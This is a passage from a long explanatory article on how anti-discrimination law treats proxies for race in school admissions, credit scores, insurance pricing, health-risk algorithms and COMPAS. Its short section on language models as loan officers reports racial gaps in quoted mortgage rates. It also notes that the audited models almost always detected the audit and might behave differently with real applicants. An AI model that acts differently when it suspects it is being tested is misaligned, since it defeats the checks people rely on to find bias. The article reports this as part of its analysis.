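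The district pointed to a 2017 report, which had found that some parts of the city sent few students to these schools. The head of the district's research office said that her staff chose the ZIP codes that sent the fewest and never looked at race. The trial judge accepted this explanation and ruled for the district without a trial.

The appeals court thought this explained how the district picked the ZIP codes but not why it wanted a ZIP code preference at all. In June 2020, three weeks after the murder of George Floyd, the district had promised to examine its work "through the lens of racial equity". That December the school board set a target of raising the Black and Hispanic share of eighth-graders who qualified for selective schools from 33.8% to at least 52% by August 2026, which it described as progress towards matching the population. The district presented the new admissions system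 as a result of its equity review. Its chief of equity testified that "the [z]ip code preference was equity", and the superintendent saw no difference between equity and racial equity.

The court also considered whether the system had affected racial groups differently. After the change, white students received fewer offers at all four schools and Asian students at three of them, while offers to Black and Hispanic students rose significantly at three. The opinion gives percentages for qualified applicants, not for offers:

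| Share of qualified applicants, 2021 → 2022 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo | 11% → 24% | 6% → 15% | 38% → 28% | 40% → 26% |
| Carver | 16% → 29% | 6% → 12% | 35% → 31% | 36% → 21% |
| Central | 11% → 22% | 6% → 13% | 38% → 32% | 39% → 26% |
| Masterman | 11% → 12% | 5% → 8% | 37% → 39% | 39% → 35% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the ZIP codes. Students qualified by their grades, attendance and essays, wherever they lived, so the table also reflects the new criteria and changes in who applied. The district said each group's share of admissions was close to its share of qualified applicants. If so, the preference may have barely changed the overall totals, though it helped individual students in the six areas. The court replied that the district had changed what "qualified" meant, so a comparison among qualified applicants could hide the effect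 of the policy as a whole.

The district also argued that it treated everyone in a ZIP code alike, regardless of race. The lender could make the same argument by pointing to the 100 white applicants it refused in East. The Third Circuit answered that any neutral rule treats people alike once it is in force, so a court has to examine the decision to adopt it. A racial purpose is enough to show intent even if it was only one motive among several, but awareness of racial effects is not enough.

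The court sent the case back for a trial. It held that a jury or judge could find both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect, but it did not require them to. If they do, the policy must survive strict scrutiny, the test that the admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed in 2023. The parents now seek only damages.

*Sargent* is a warning to anyone who builds a scoring system. The research office's procedure was about as race-blind as possible, since it ranked ZIP codes by a single number that on its face had nothing to do with race. That did not protect the district, because its leaders had said what they hoped the new system would achieve.

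### The Montgomery County case

Appeals courts disagree about how to measure the effect of a policy like Philadelphia's. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants to a school, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 45% to 35%. In the Third Circuit, the ten-point drop can count as a discriminatory effect, but in the First and Fourth Circuits it can't, because the group's share of places is still larger than its share of applicants. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that comparing results before and after a change would turn the old numbers into an "immutable quota". The Third Circuit considers this fear unfounded, since challengers must also prove a discriminatory purpose.

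On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in a case about four selective middle-school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. The parents who brought the case say in the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that a consultant's 2016 report found large racial disparities in admissions, and that the school system then began comparing applicants with pupils at similar schools instead of with the whole county. They report that the Asian American share of students invited to one of the science programs fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

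During the pandemic, the county switched to a lottery for students who scored above a cut-off on a standard test. The cut-off depends on the poverty level of a student's school. According to the parents' figures, students at the richest schools had to score at the 93rd percentile of the district in mathematics to enter the science lottery, while students at the poorest schools had to score at the 60th. Asian American students are concentrated at the richer schools. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) quotes the school system's reply that its plan is "a colorblind lottery".

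The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit because Asian American students' share of admissions was still at least as large as their share of the applicant pool. The parents had asked the Supreme Court whether they must show any disparate impact before a court considers evidence of intent. According to the docket of *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Court accepted the narrower question of whether they must show a disparate impact on the group as a whole, relative to its share of the applicant pool. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026 and the school board's on January 19, 2027. As of late November, the docket listed no argument date.

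A ruling for the parents would make it easier to challenge neutral criteria that a public body adopted with race in mind, including a city's scoring model. It would not help people harmed by a model that nobody designed with race in mind, because they would still have to prove intent.

### Meters, housing and European law

European law also separates direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination doesn't always require proof of intent. In Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ put meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that people in the district tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

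In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but pointed to several signs of discrimination: CHEZ used the high meters only in Roma districts, had blamed the tampering mainly on Roma people, and had offered little evidence because it considered the problem common knowledge. Once such facts suggest discrimination, EU law makes the company prove that it did not discriminate.

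The reasons for a policy still matter under this ruling, but a complainant doesn't have to prove hostility or a plan to harm anyone. A stereotype about who steals electricity can be enough. Nikolova could complain even though she was not Roma, because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. By that reasoning, white applicants from East could bring a claim if the lender had refused the district for reasons connected with its Black residents.

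Denmark's "non-Western" category raised the question of whether an official label refers to ethnicity. Danish law sets special rules for certain poor housing areas where more than half the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Landlords there must reduce public family housing to 40% of homes, and tenants can lose their leases. These rules do not apply to areas with similar social problems but fewer such residents. The government argued that the category concerns countries of origin, not ethnicity. In 2017, the Court of Justice had held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. That case concerned a Danish finance company that asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification.

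But the housing category also includes people born in Denmark, some of them citizens, and it groups countries as different as Somalia and Japan. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the law may amount to direct discrimination by ethnic origin and left the decision to the Danish court. The state had defined the category itself, so nobody needed a statistical test to find it, and the dispute was over what the label meant.

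A feature can also be so closely tied to a protected attribute that using it is direct discrimination whatever the reason. In 1990 the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground. The same year, Britain's highest court held that a council had discriminated by sex when it let people of state pension age swim free, because that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council had meant to help pensioners, but this did not change the result.

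In their 2024 paper on unlawful proxy discrimination, Weerts and colleagues apply this line of cases, which they call inherent direct discrimination, to algorithms. They propose two tests. The feature must have enough capacity to stand in for the protected attribute, and the model must use it. Both tests matter because, as the X-ray studies showed, a model can contain information about race that doesn't affect its decisions. How much capacity is enough matters a great deal because direct discrimination generally can't be justified.

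The lender's district would probably fall short, since a quarter of the people in East are white. A combination of features that identified race almost perfectly would be a stronger candidate, even if the developers had never noticed it. The lender's position under the different rules is roughly as follows:

| Rule | What a challenger must show | Can the lender justify the refusals? |
|---|---|---|
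| US credit law, as the CFPB now reads it | The lender chose or kept the district in order to disadvantage Black applicants | Generally no |
| US Fair Housing Act, if the loans are mortgages | The refusals fall disproportionately on Black applicants | Yes, if they serve a valid interest that a less discriminatory rule could not |
| EU direct discrimination | Ethnic origin was a reason for refusing East, or living there is inseparable from it | Generally no |
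| EU indirect discrimination | The rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage | Yes, if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim |

### The worry about racial balancing

Defenders of an intent requirement can draw on the philosophical argument that only someone who treats race as a reason has selected people by race. The FTC adds that almost every policy affects some group more than others. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who has not had to pay. If nearly every policy has a disparate impact, officials have wide discretion over whom to pursue, and they can attach the stigma of racism to people who never wanted to discriminate.

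The CFPB and the FTC also worry that lenders who can't predict which racial gaps will bring a lawsuit may try to eliminate them all. The surest way to do this is to adjust their decisions until the results match across racial groups. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". On this view, the law pressures firms into the disparate treatment it is supposed to prevent.

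The strength of this objection depends on what the lender does about the gap. It could lower the cut-off for Black applicants until both groups have the same refusal rate, which would be open disparate treatment. Or it could replace the district with missed payments and apply the new rule to everyone. The objection is much stronger against the lower cut-off, but it also has some force against the new rule, because the lender adopted that rule after comparing results by race.

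The pressure to balance has limits. A lender can defend a gap by showing that its policy serves a real need. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court warned against quotas and held that a statistical disparity is not enough without proof that the defendant's policy caused it. Some commenters also pointed out to the CFPB that approving one borrower doesn't require refusing another, whereas selective schools have a fixed number of places. The CFPB relies on lenders' incentives, industry comments and judges' opinions, which make the pressure plausible but don't show how often lenders give in to it.

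An intent requirement can discourage companies from finding and correcting racial disparities, especially when decisions are automated. The lender whose training program found East can refuse 300 Black applicants and leave no evidence of a racial purpose. But if its staff notice and write a memo proposing a different model because the current one turns away too many Black people, the memo is evidence that they acted because of race. A strict intent rule therefore puts the lender at more legal risk for correcting the disparity than for causing it, which gives it a reason not to look. People who think the wrong lies in treating race as a reason will accept this result, while those who think discrimination law should also remove needless barriers will find it perverse.

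### Caps and race-aware design

The legal scholar Frank Fagan proposes capping a variable's proxy power. A lender could then test each feature in advance, and no one would have to examine the lender's motives. But people would have to agree on what to measure. A cap on how well a feature predicts race would apply equally to the lender's use of district in cases A and B. A cap on the part of the feature's weight that comes from race would limit the use of district only in case A, where Black borrowers default more often wherever they live. A cap on single variables would also miss features that reveal race only in combination.

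Pauline Kim, another legal scholar, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the law does not always forbid developers from deliberately taking race into account, and that many ways of removing bias from a model are not racial preferences and need no special justification. Developers make many choices about targets, data and features, and no applicant has a right to the model that an earlier set of choices would have produced. A developer who finds that the training data misrepresent Black borrowers and corrects the data before using the model has not taken a loan away from anyone.

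*Ricci* gives this argument some support. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. But the Court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares draft models is arguably at that earlier stage.

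Philadelphia also changed its rules before anyone had applied under them, and the Third Circuit still sent the case to trial. Kim wrote before that ruling and before the Supreme Court's 2023 admissions decision, so timing alone may no longer protect a race-aware design. The purpose of the change probably matters more. A lender that adds rent payments to its model because it has too little data on people with few past loans can defend the change as improving predictions for everyone. It will find it harder to deny that race was the reason if it chooses the less accurate of two models because that model rejects fewer Black applicants.

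## Credit and insurance scores

In the made-up example, the lender's district could predict default because it revealed race (case A) or for reasons unrelated to race (case B). In 2003 Congress asked two agencies to find out which case real scores resemble. The Federal Reserve studied credit scores, and the FTC studied the scores that car insurers calculate from their customers' credit records. Both reported in 2007, using data from 2000 to 2004, before the financial crisis and before machine learning became common in lending. The findings are therefore historical, but researchers still compare their results with them.

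### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

Credit records don't include race. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) matched 301,536 anonymous credit records with the race people had given when they applied for a Social Security card. On a scale that ranked everyone's score from 1 to 100, the average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood removed more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

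To test for proxies, the researchers built their own scoring model. They started with 312 facts from the credit records and kept the 19 that best predicted serious trouble with a debt, such as a payment 90 days late, over the next 18 months. Then they recalculated the weights twice, once using only white people's records and once using everyone's records with race added, as in the two-regression test. Each racial group's average score hardly changed in either version. The same procedure was able to detect a proxy for age, since it showed that the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for it.

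Borrowers with higher scores defaulted less often in every group, but Black borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers with the same score. They also paid somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with the same score. The Federal Reserve found that loan terms explained almost none of the extra defaults, although higher interest could in principle have caused them.

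Race can predict default at a given score without the score being a proxy for race, as the omitted-variable formula shows. Suppose 20% of people with low scores and 5% of people with high scores are Black, and Black borrowers default 6 percentage points more often than other borrowers with the same score. Leaving race out then adds 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points to the difference in default rates between low and high scorers. If that difference is 30 points, only 3% of it comes from race.

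### The FTC's study of car insurance scores

Insurers use credit records to predict how much customers will claim, not whether they will pay their bills. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that the scores do predict claims, but could not establish why. Among Black customers, 26% had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest. The typical Black customer ranked at the 23rd percentile, the typical Hispanic customer at the 32nd and the typical white customer at the 54th. Adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income raised the Black and Hispanic figures only to the 27th and 37th percentiles.

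The FTC then ran the two-regression test on actual claims. This table compares the expected cost of claims for customers in the lowest tenth of scores with the cost for those in the highest tenth:

| Type of cover | Race left out | Race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to others | 2.20 times | 2.10 times |
| Collision | 2.03 times | 1.93 times |
| Theft and other damage | 1.95 times | 1.74 times |

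The added variables account for about 8% of the extra risk in the first row, 10% in the second and 22% in the third. The last figure is the least reliable, because the FTC had no good measure of how theft varies from place to place. The FTC found no proxy effect for a fourth type of cover, damage to other people's property.

Using scores raised the predicted risk of Black customers by 10% on average. The increase was 8.9% with weights from the models that included race, so about a ninth of the effect came from the scores standing in for race and the other variables. The Federal Trade Commission called this a small proxy effect and found proportionally similar effects for three of four other variables, including how long someone had been a customer. Scores also predicted claims among Black customers alone and among Hispanic customers alone, which they could not do if they only revealed race.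 The scores would still be a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's original wording ("at least in part").

The FTC also tried to build a score that predicted claims just as well but had smaller racial gaps. In separate attempts, it included race while choosing the variables, used only white customers' records, and gave less weight to the variables that differed most between racial groups. None of these approaches worked, though the FTC accepted that someone else might succeed.

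Critics distrusted the study's data, which came from five insurers with 27% of the market, according to the trade publication insideARM. It also reported that one of the five commissioners dissented because she doubted "the integrity of the underlying data set". The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) called the study "biased insurance industry propaganda". Selective data could have distorted the size of the proxy effect, but the Federal Reserve used credit bureau records and reached a similar conclusion about credit scores.

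### Credit scores since 2007

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people in *Credit Access in the United States*, the closest modern successor to the Federal Reserve's study. In 2020 the average VantageScore, a widely used credit score, was 746 for Asian people, 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. The typical Black person's score was too low for a conventional mortgage.

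As in 2007, people of different races with the same score had different risks. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. In 2022 the company behind VantageScore had reported no such racial bias, but it had estimated race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and found that the ZIP-code estimates were the main reason it differed from theirs.

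By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on a debt in the previous four years, most often on bills such as phone, gas or electricity. Income differences explain about 15% of this gap, and income and wealth together explain at most about a third. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages, and estimate that childhood surroundings cause at least half of the differences in repayment between places, mostly for reasons other than adult income. Their evidence that this applies to the racial gap is only suggestive.

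### Machine learning in mortgages

The 2007 studies used fairly simple models, which add up points for each fact in a credit record. A more flexible model could widen the gap between groups by making better use of lawful information. Suppose debt is risky mainly for people whose income changes from month to month. A simple model gives debt the same weight for everyone, while a flexible one can raise the predicted risk just for people with both debt and irregular income. If Black applicants are more likely than white applicants to have both, the gap will grow, even though the combination is equally risky among white applicants. A flexible model could also widen the gap by combining features that together reveal race, as in the example of renters with cars.

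*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the wider gaps between groups came mainly from the models' flexibility rather than from features that resembled race. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers write that the share attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the two are calculated, although the overall conclusion does not.

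The gaps were mostly in interest rates. Better predictions would probably lead lenders to approve more people in every group, but Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers could pay higher rates on average. Critics could therefore disagree about whether machine learning helped, depending on whether they compare refusals or interest rates.

Flexible models can also help minority borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default. Their model was more accurate for young people, people on low incomes and minority groups, mainly because it handled poor-quality data better, and it improved these groups' standing. The two studies cover different types of borrowing and use different baselines, so they don't directly contradict each other. But together they suggest that a new model's effect on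 racial gaps is hard to predict without testing it.

### What an online lender charged

Researchers rarely see all the data that a lender uses. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained this data from a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They studied 79,251 loans from 2019. If the platform priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have earned about the same return. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. The platform had therefore charged Black borrowers less than their repayment would justify.

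The platform did not intend a discount, since it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and had set relatively high return targets for Black borrowers. The gap also did not seem to arise because Black borrowers were better at shopping around. Coots and colleagues built their own model from the platform's features and found that, without race, it underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The model also overestimated women's risk, and loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Leaving out a protected attribute can therefore help one disadvantaged group and hurt another.

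Adding race and gender corrected the predictions, but it would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667. Coots and colleagues note that lenders cannot legally use such a model because doing so would be disparate treatment. The law they describe could also have treated the original price differences as disparate impact, but the CFPB's 2026 rule rejects disparate impact liability for credit.

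The study has two main weaknesses. It covers only pricing, so a platform that wrongly refused many Black applicants could still have passed the test. It also estimates race from surname and address, so the race probabilities in its model may also contain some information about neighbourhoods.

### Language models as loan officers

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five language models, the programs behind chatbots, as loan officers by asking them to quote mortgage rates for applicants identified as Black or white. When given a short description of the applicant, three models showed a racial gap of at least 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points), the average gap that an earlier study had found in actual mortgages. When given a fuller financial profile, four of the five showed a larger gap than the earlier study had found after adjusting for similar factors. This was a test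 of disparate treatment rather than of proxies, because the models were told the applicant's race.

More recent tests use names instead. *Fair Outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details but names associated with Black or white people. The models' decisions looked fair, but their internal processing did not.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) reported on 40,726 requests to five language models about hiring, lending and medical triage. Applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable demographic difference, although the method did detect biases planted to test it. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect measured.

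This is good evidence against a large effect of names in those models, but the models nearly always detected an obvious audit and might behave differently with real applicants. Tests that change only a name also can't find the kind of proxy at issue in most lending disputes, because a model could treat Greg and Jamal identically and still reject everyone from East.

### The Earnest settlement

The dispute over the student lender Earnest concerned its use of the applicant's college. Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. Its first model for these loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights that staff thought would predict default. One variable was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan default associated with a college. Earnest converted this rate into a subscore and added it to the applicant's total. Applicants with higher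 totals got better interest rates.

An applicant could lose points because of how other people from the same college repaid their loans. Suppose two nurses have the same salary and have never missed a payment, but 4% of borrowers from one nurse's college default, compared with 15% from the other's. The second nurse will get the lower score.

The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Attorney General's document setting out the allegations and settlement, gives no figures for the disparity. The likely explanation is that Black and Hispanic applicants more often came from colleges with high default rates. If so, the college would work like the lender's district. Earnest stopped using the variable in this model in September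 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement.

The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and had no firm procedure for checking whether its chosen variables predicted default. It said the company had designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the earlier one's decisions. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card. Staff chose the reasons given in refusal letters from a menu that sometimes left out some of the educational variables, so an applicant whose college had lowered their score might be given a different reason.

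Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law. It settled in July 2025 without a trial, so no court decided whether the default rate was a proxy for race or whether Earnest could justify using it. The company agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and change how it governs its models, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It may no longer use cohort default rates or school rankings in its models, and it must drop the automatic rejection based on immigration status. It must also test its models for unfair lending every year and after major changes, keep records of their data and results, give applicants accurate reasons for refusals, and report to the state on its compliance for several years.

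The published allegations don't show whether the default rate resembled case A or case B. The state could object to the variable's effects without settling that question. It based its claim partly on the federal credit law and partly on Massachusetts consumer law, which the CFPB's 2026 rule doesn't change.

### Testing insurers in Colorado and New York

Colorado and New York require insurers to show that their models do not discriminate against protected groups. As Huang and Hooker explain, the tests specified by the two states' regulators check whether prices differ between racial groups after adjusting for accepted risk factors, and whether any rating variable fails the two-regression test. Some of these details come from a 2023 Colorado draft for life insurance, which allowed a price gap of up to 5%. The rules insurers must follow may differ from it.

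An ordinary significance test checks whether the data disprove the assumption that there is no gap. An insurer can therefore pass just because the sample is small, or fail over a gap of a few cents because the sample is very large. Huang and Hooker propose reversing the burden of proof, so that an insurer would pass only if the whole margin of error around its estimated gap fell within a tolerance set in advance. It would fail if the whole margin lay outside the tolerance, and the regulator would ask for more data if the margin straddled the limit.

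They tried this test on quotes from 34 car insurers for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, in 923 Illinois ZIP codes. The average quote was $482 a year where at least half the residents were not white and $356 elsewhere. Quotes were therefore 35.5% higher in the first group, although the state's figures for insurers' losses were only 11.6% higher there. All 34 insurers failed the test, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year after adjustment for these losses and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago.

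The result depends on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required the price ratio to stay between 0.80 and 1.25 and the gap to stay within $18.51, or 5% of the average premium. Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, charged about 9% more in the minority areas. It would have passed on the ratio alone, but its $34 gap was too large.

The proxy test required a variable's weight to change by more than 10% when the racial make-up of the ZIP code was added to the model. Of the 34 insurers with statistically significant changes, only 16 met this condition. The only rating variable available was the state's measure of losses, which insurers are supposed to use. A large change in its weight suggests that prices follow an area's racial make-up as well as its losses, but doesn't show which of the insurer's own variables is responsible.

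The losses also dated from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes were from 2017. Insurers have objected that the state's averages are a poor substitute for their own risk models. The driver always had excellent credit, so differences in credit scores can't explain the price gaps. The Illinois results therefore concern geography and don't conflict with the FTC's findings on credit.

### Equal accuracy and unequal averages

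Lenders often reply to critics that a score can be equally accurate for every group and still have different averages across groups. Accuracy here usually means calibration, which requires that people with the same score default at the same rate, whatever their race. If one group defaults more often, an accurate score will be lower for that group on average.

This is a good answer to the claim that a gap in average scores proves bias. The 2007 studies are also evidence against the stronger claim that scores merely stand in for race, since the scores predicted outcomes within each group and changed little when race was taken into account. But the evidence for equal accuracy is weaker. Bakker and colleagues and the Federal Reserve both found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same score. This error makes Black borrowers look safer than they are on average,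 so it doesn't support the criticism that the scores are too harsh on the group as a whole. It may not hold for every kind of loan, since Bakker and colleagues cite research that found no such error among mortgage applicants.

Even perfect calibration can leave individuals with a complaint. Suppose 30% of people with a low score default and 10% of people with a high score do, and these rates are the same for Black and white borrowers:

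| | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 600 | 200 |
| High score | 400 | 800 |
| Will repay | 780 | 860 |
| Will repay but have a low score | 420 | 140 |

The score means the same thing for both groups. But 54% of the Black borrowers who will repay have a low score, compared with 16% of the white borrowers who will repay. A lender that refuses everyone with a low score will therefore turn away reliable Black borrowers more than three times as often as reliable white ones. Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores, with racial gaps even among people who had the same later repayment record.

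A score can also be calibrated without using the best information available. In case B, a score based only on the district is perfectly calibrated, yet it rejects 83% of Black applicants, most of whom would have repaid. Payment histories might separate the reliable borrowers in East from the others. Bakker and colleagues cite work by Blattner and Nelson showing that thin credit files cause a related problem, in which minority borrowers who repay reliably are grouped with riskier people. Better data on each person could help these borrowers even if the average gap between the groups remained.

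## Arrests and health costs as prediction targets

A lender can see whether a borrower repaid, but many other organisations can't observe the outcome they care about. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its files list only the people police arrested. A hospital wants to know who will be seriously ill, but the figure it has is the cost of each patient's care. A model trained on these records predicts a proxy for the real outcome, and that proxy may track the outcome better in one racial group than in another.

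The relationship is simple:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of being recorded

Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups commit an offence in a year, and police catch 40% of the offenders in the first group and 20% in the second. The arrest rates are 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% and 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. A model that accurately predicts arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, though its members are no more likely to offend.

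The usual checks would miss this. The scores are calibrated, because police arrest 4% of the people who score 4%. The two-regression test uses the recorded outcome as the true one, so it would count the 2-point difference between the groups as a real difference in risk.

Removing inputs that correlate with race doesn't fix the target either. If the developer removed them all, both groups would get the same average score of 3%. But the model would still predict arrest, so within each group it would give higher scores to people whom police watch more closely, such as those who are often out late. It would also predict arrests less accurately, which gives the developer a reason to put the inputs back.

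This problem affects some targets less. Yang and Dobbie's New York models predicted missed court dates, which courts record without relying on police patrols.

### Health costs in place of illness

The best-documented case comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients who need more help, such as attention from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind score about 200 million people a year. This one left out race and used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict its target, each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

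The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

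Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score predicted cost with little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that it may come from distrust of doctors, doctors' own attitudes, and practical obstacles such as transport and childcare. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which patients with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

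They then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% for risk:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
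| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share. An insurer that mainly wants to find expensive patients could still defend the first model, which is best at finding them. That defence is weaker for a programme meant to improve care. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mostly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

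Doctors did little to correct the scores, although the hospital asked them to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the company to build a better target into a later version.

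The case has since become a standard warning about choosing targets. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, from 2022, tells reviewers to ask whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed conventional validation, because it reliably measures how much care people use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication partly answers this concern, but the size of the gap could be quite different in another company's product.

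### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica called biased in 2016, has a similar problem, because researchers can check its predictions only against new arrests. But the public argument was mostly about how to measure errors. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) summarises ProPublica's best-known finding, which came from records in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The share of defendants with no new arrest who were rated high-risk is called the false-positive rate.

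The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group were arrested again. This proportion is called the positive predictive value.

Both sides described the data correctly. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 450 | 300 |
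| No new arrest | 550 | 700 |
| High risk, new arrest | 300 | 200 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 150 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 14% |

The tool identifies two-thirds of the people with a new arrest in each group, and two-thirds of its high-risk ratings turn out to be right in each group. Yet the false-positive rate is almost twice as high for Black defendants. The definitions of these measures imply a formula:

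false-positive rate = S × (1 − V) ÷ V × p ÷ (1 − p)

S is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated high-risk, V is the positive predictive value and p is the group's rate of new arrests. If S and V are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ. A developer could make those rates equal by letting S differ, but the tool would then miss a larger share of future arrests in one group. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) lists the only two exceptions, which are a tool that never makes mistakes and groups with the same outcome rate. The same arithmetic explains why the calibrated credit score in the example turned away reliable Black borrowers more often than reliable white ones.

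ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend, since it gives the chance of being wrongly labeled, while Northpointe's matters to a judge who has the label and needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) also reports that the share of white defendants who reoffended was higher than the share rated high-risk, and that the reverse was true for Black defendants. This gap got less attention.

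The impossibility result concerns recorded arrests, and a score can have equal predictive value for arrests without having equal predictive value for offences. Suppose that 450 people in each group reoffend, and that police arrest all the Black reoffenders but only two-thirds of the white ones, regardless of their risk rating. The table would be the same. But the 200 high-risk white defendants with a new arrest would be only two-thirds of those who reoffended. The full number would be 300, which is every white defendant the tool rated high-risk. A high-risk rating would then be right for 100% of white defendants and 67% of Black defendants. These numbers are extreme, but a developer who has only arrest data can't rule out a smaller disparity of the same kind.

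### Arrests for violent crime

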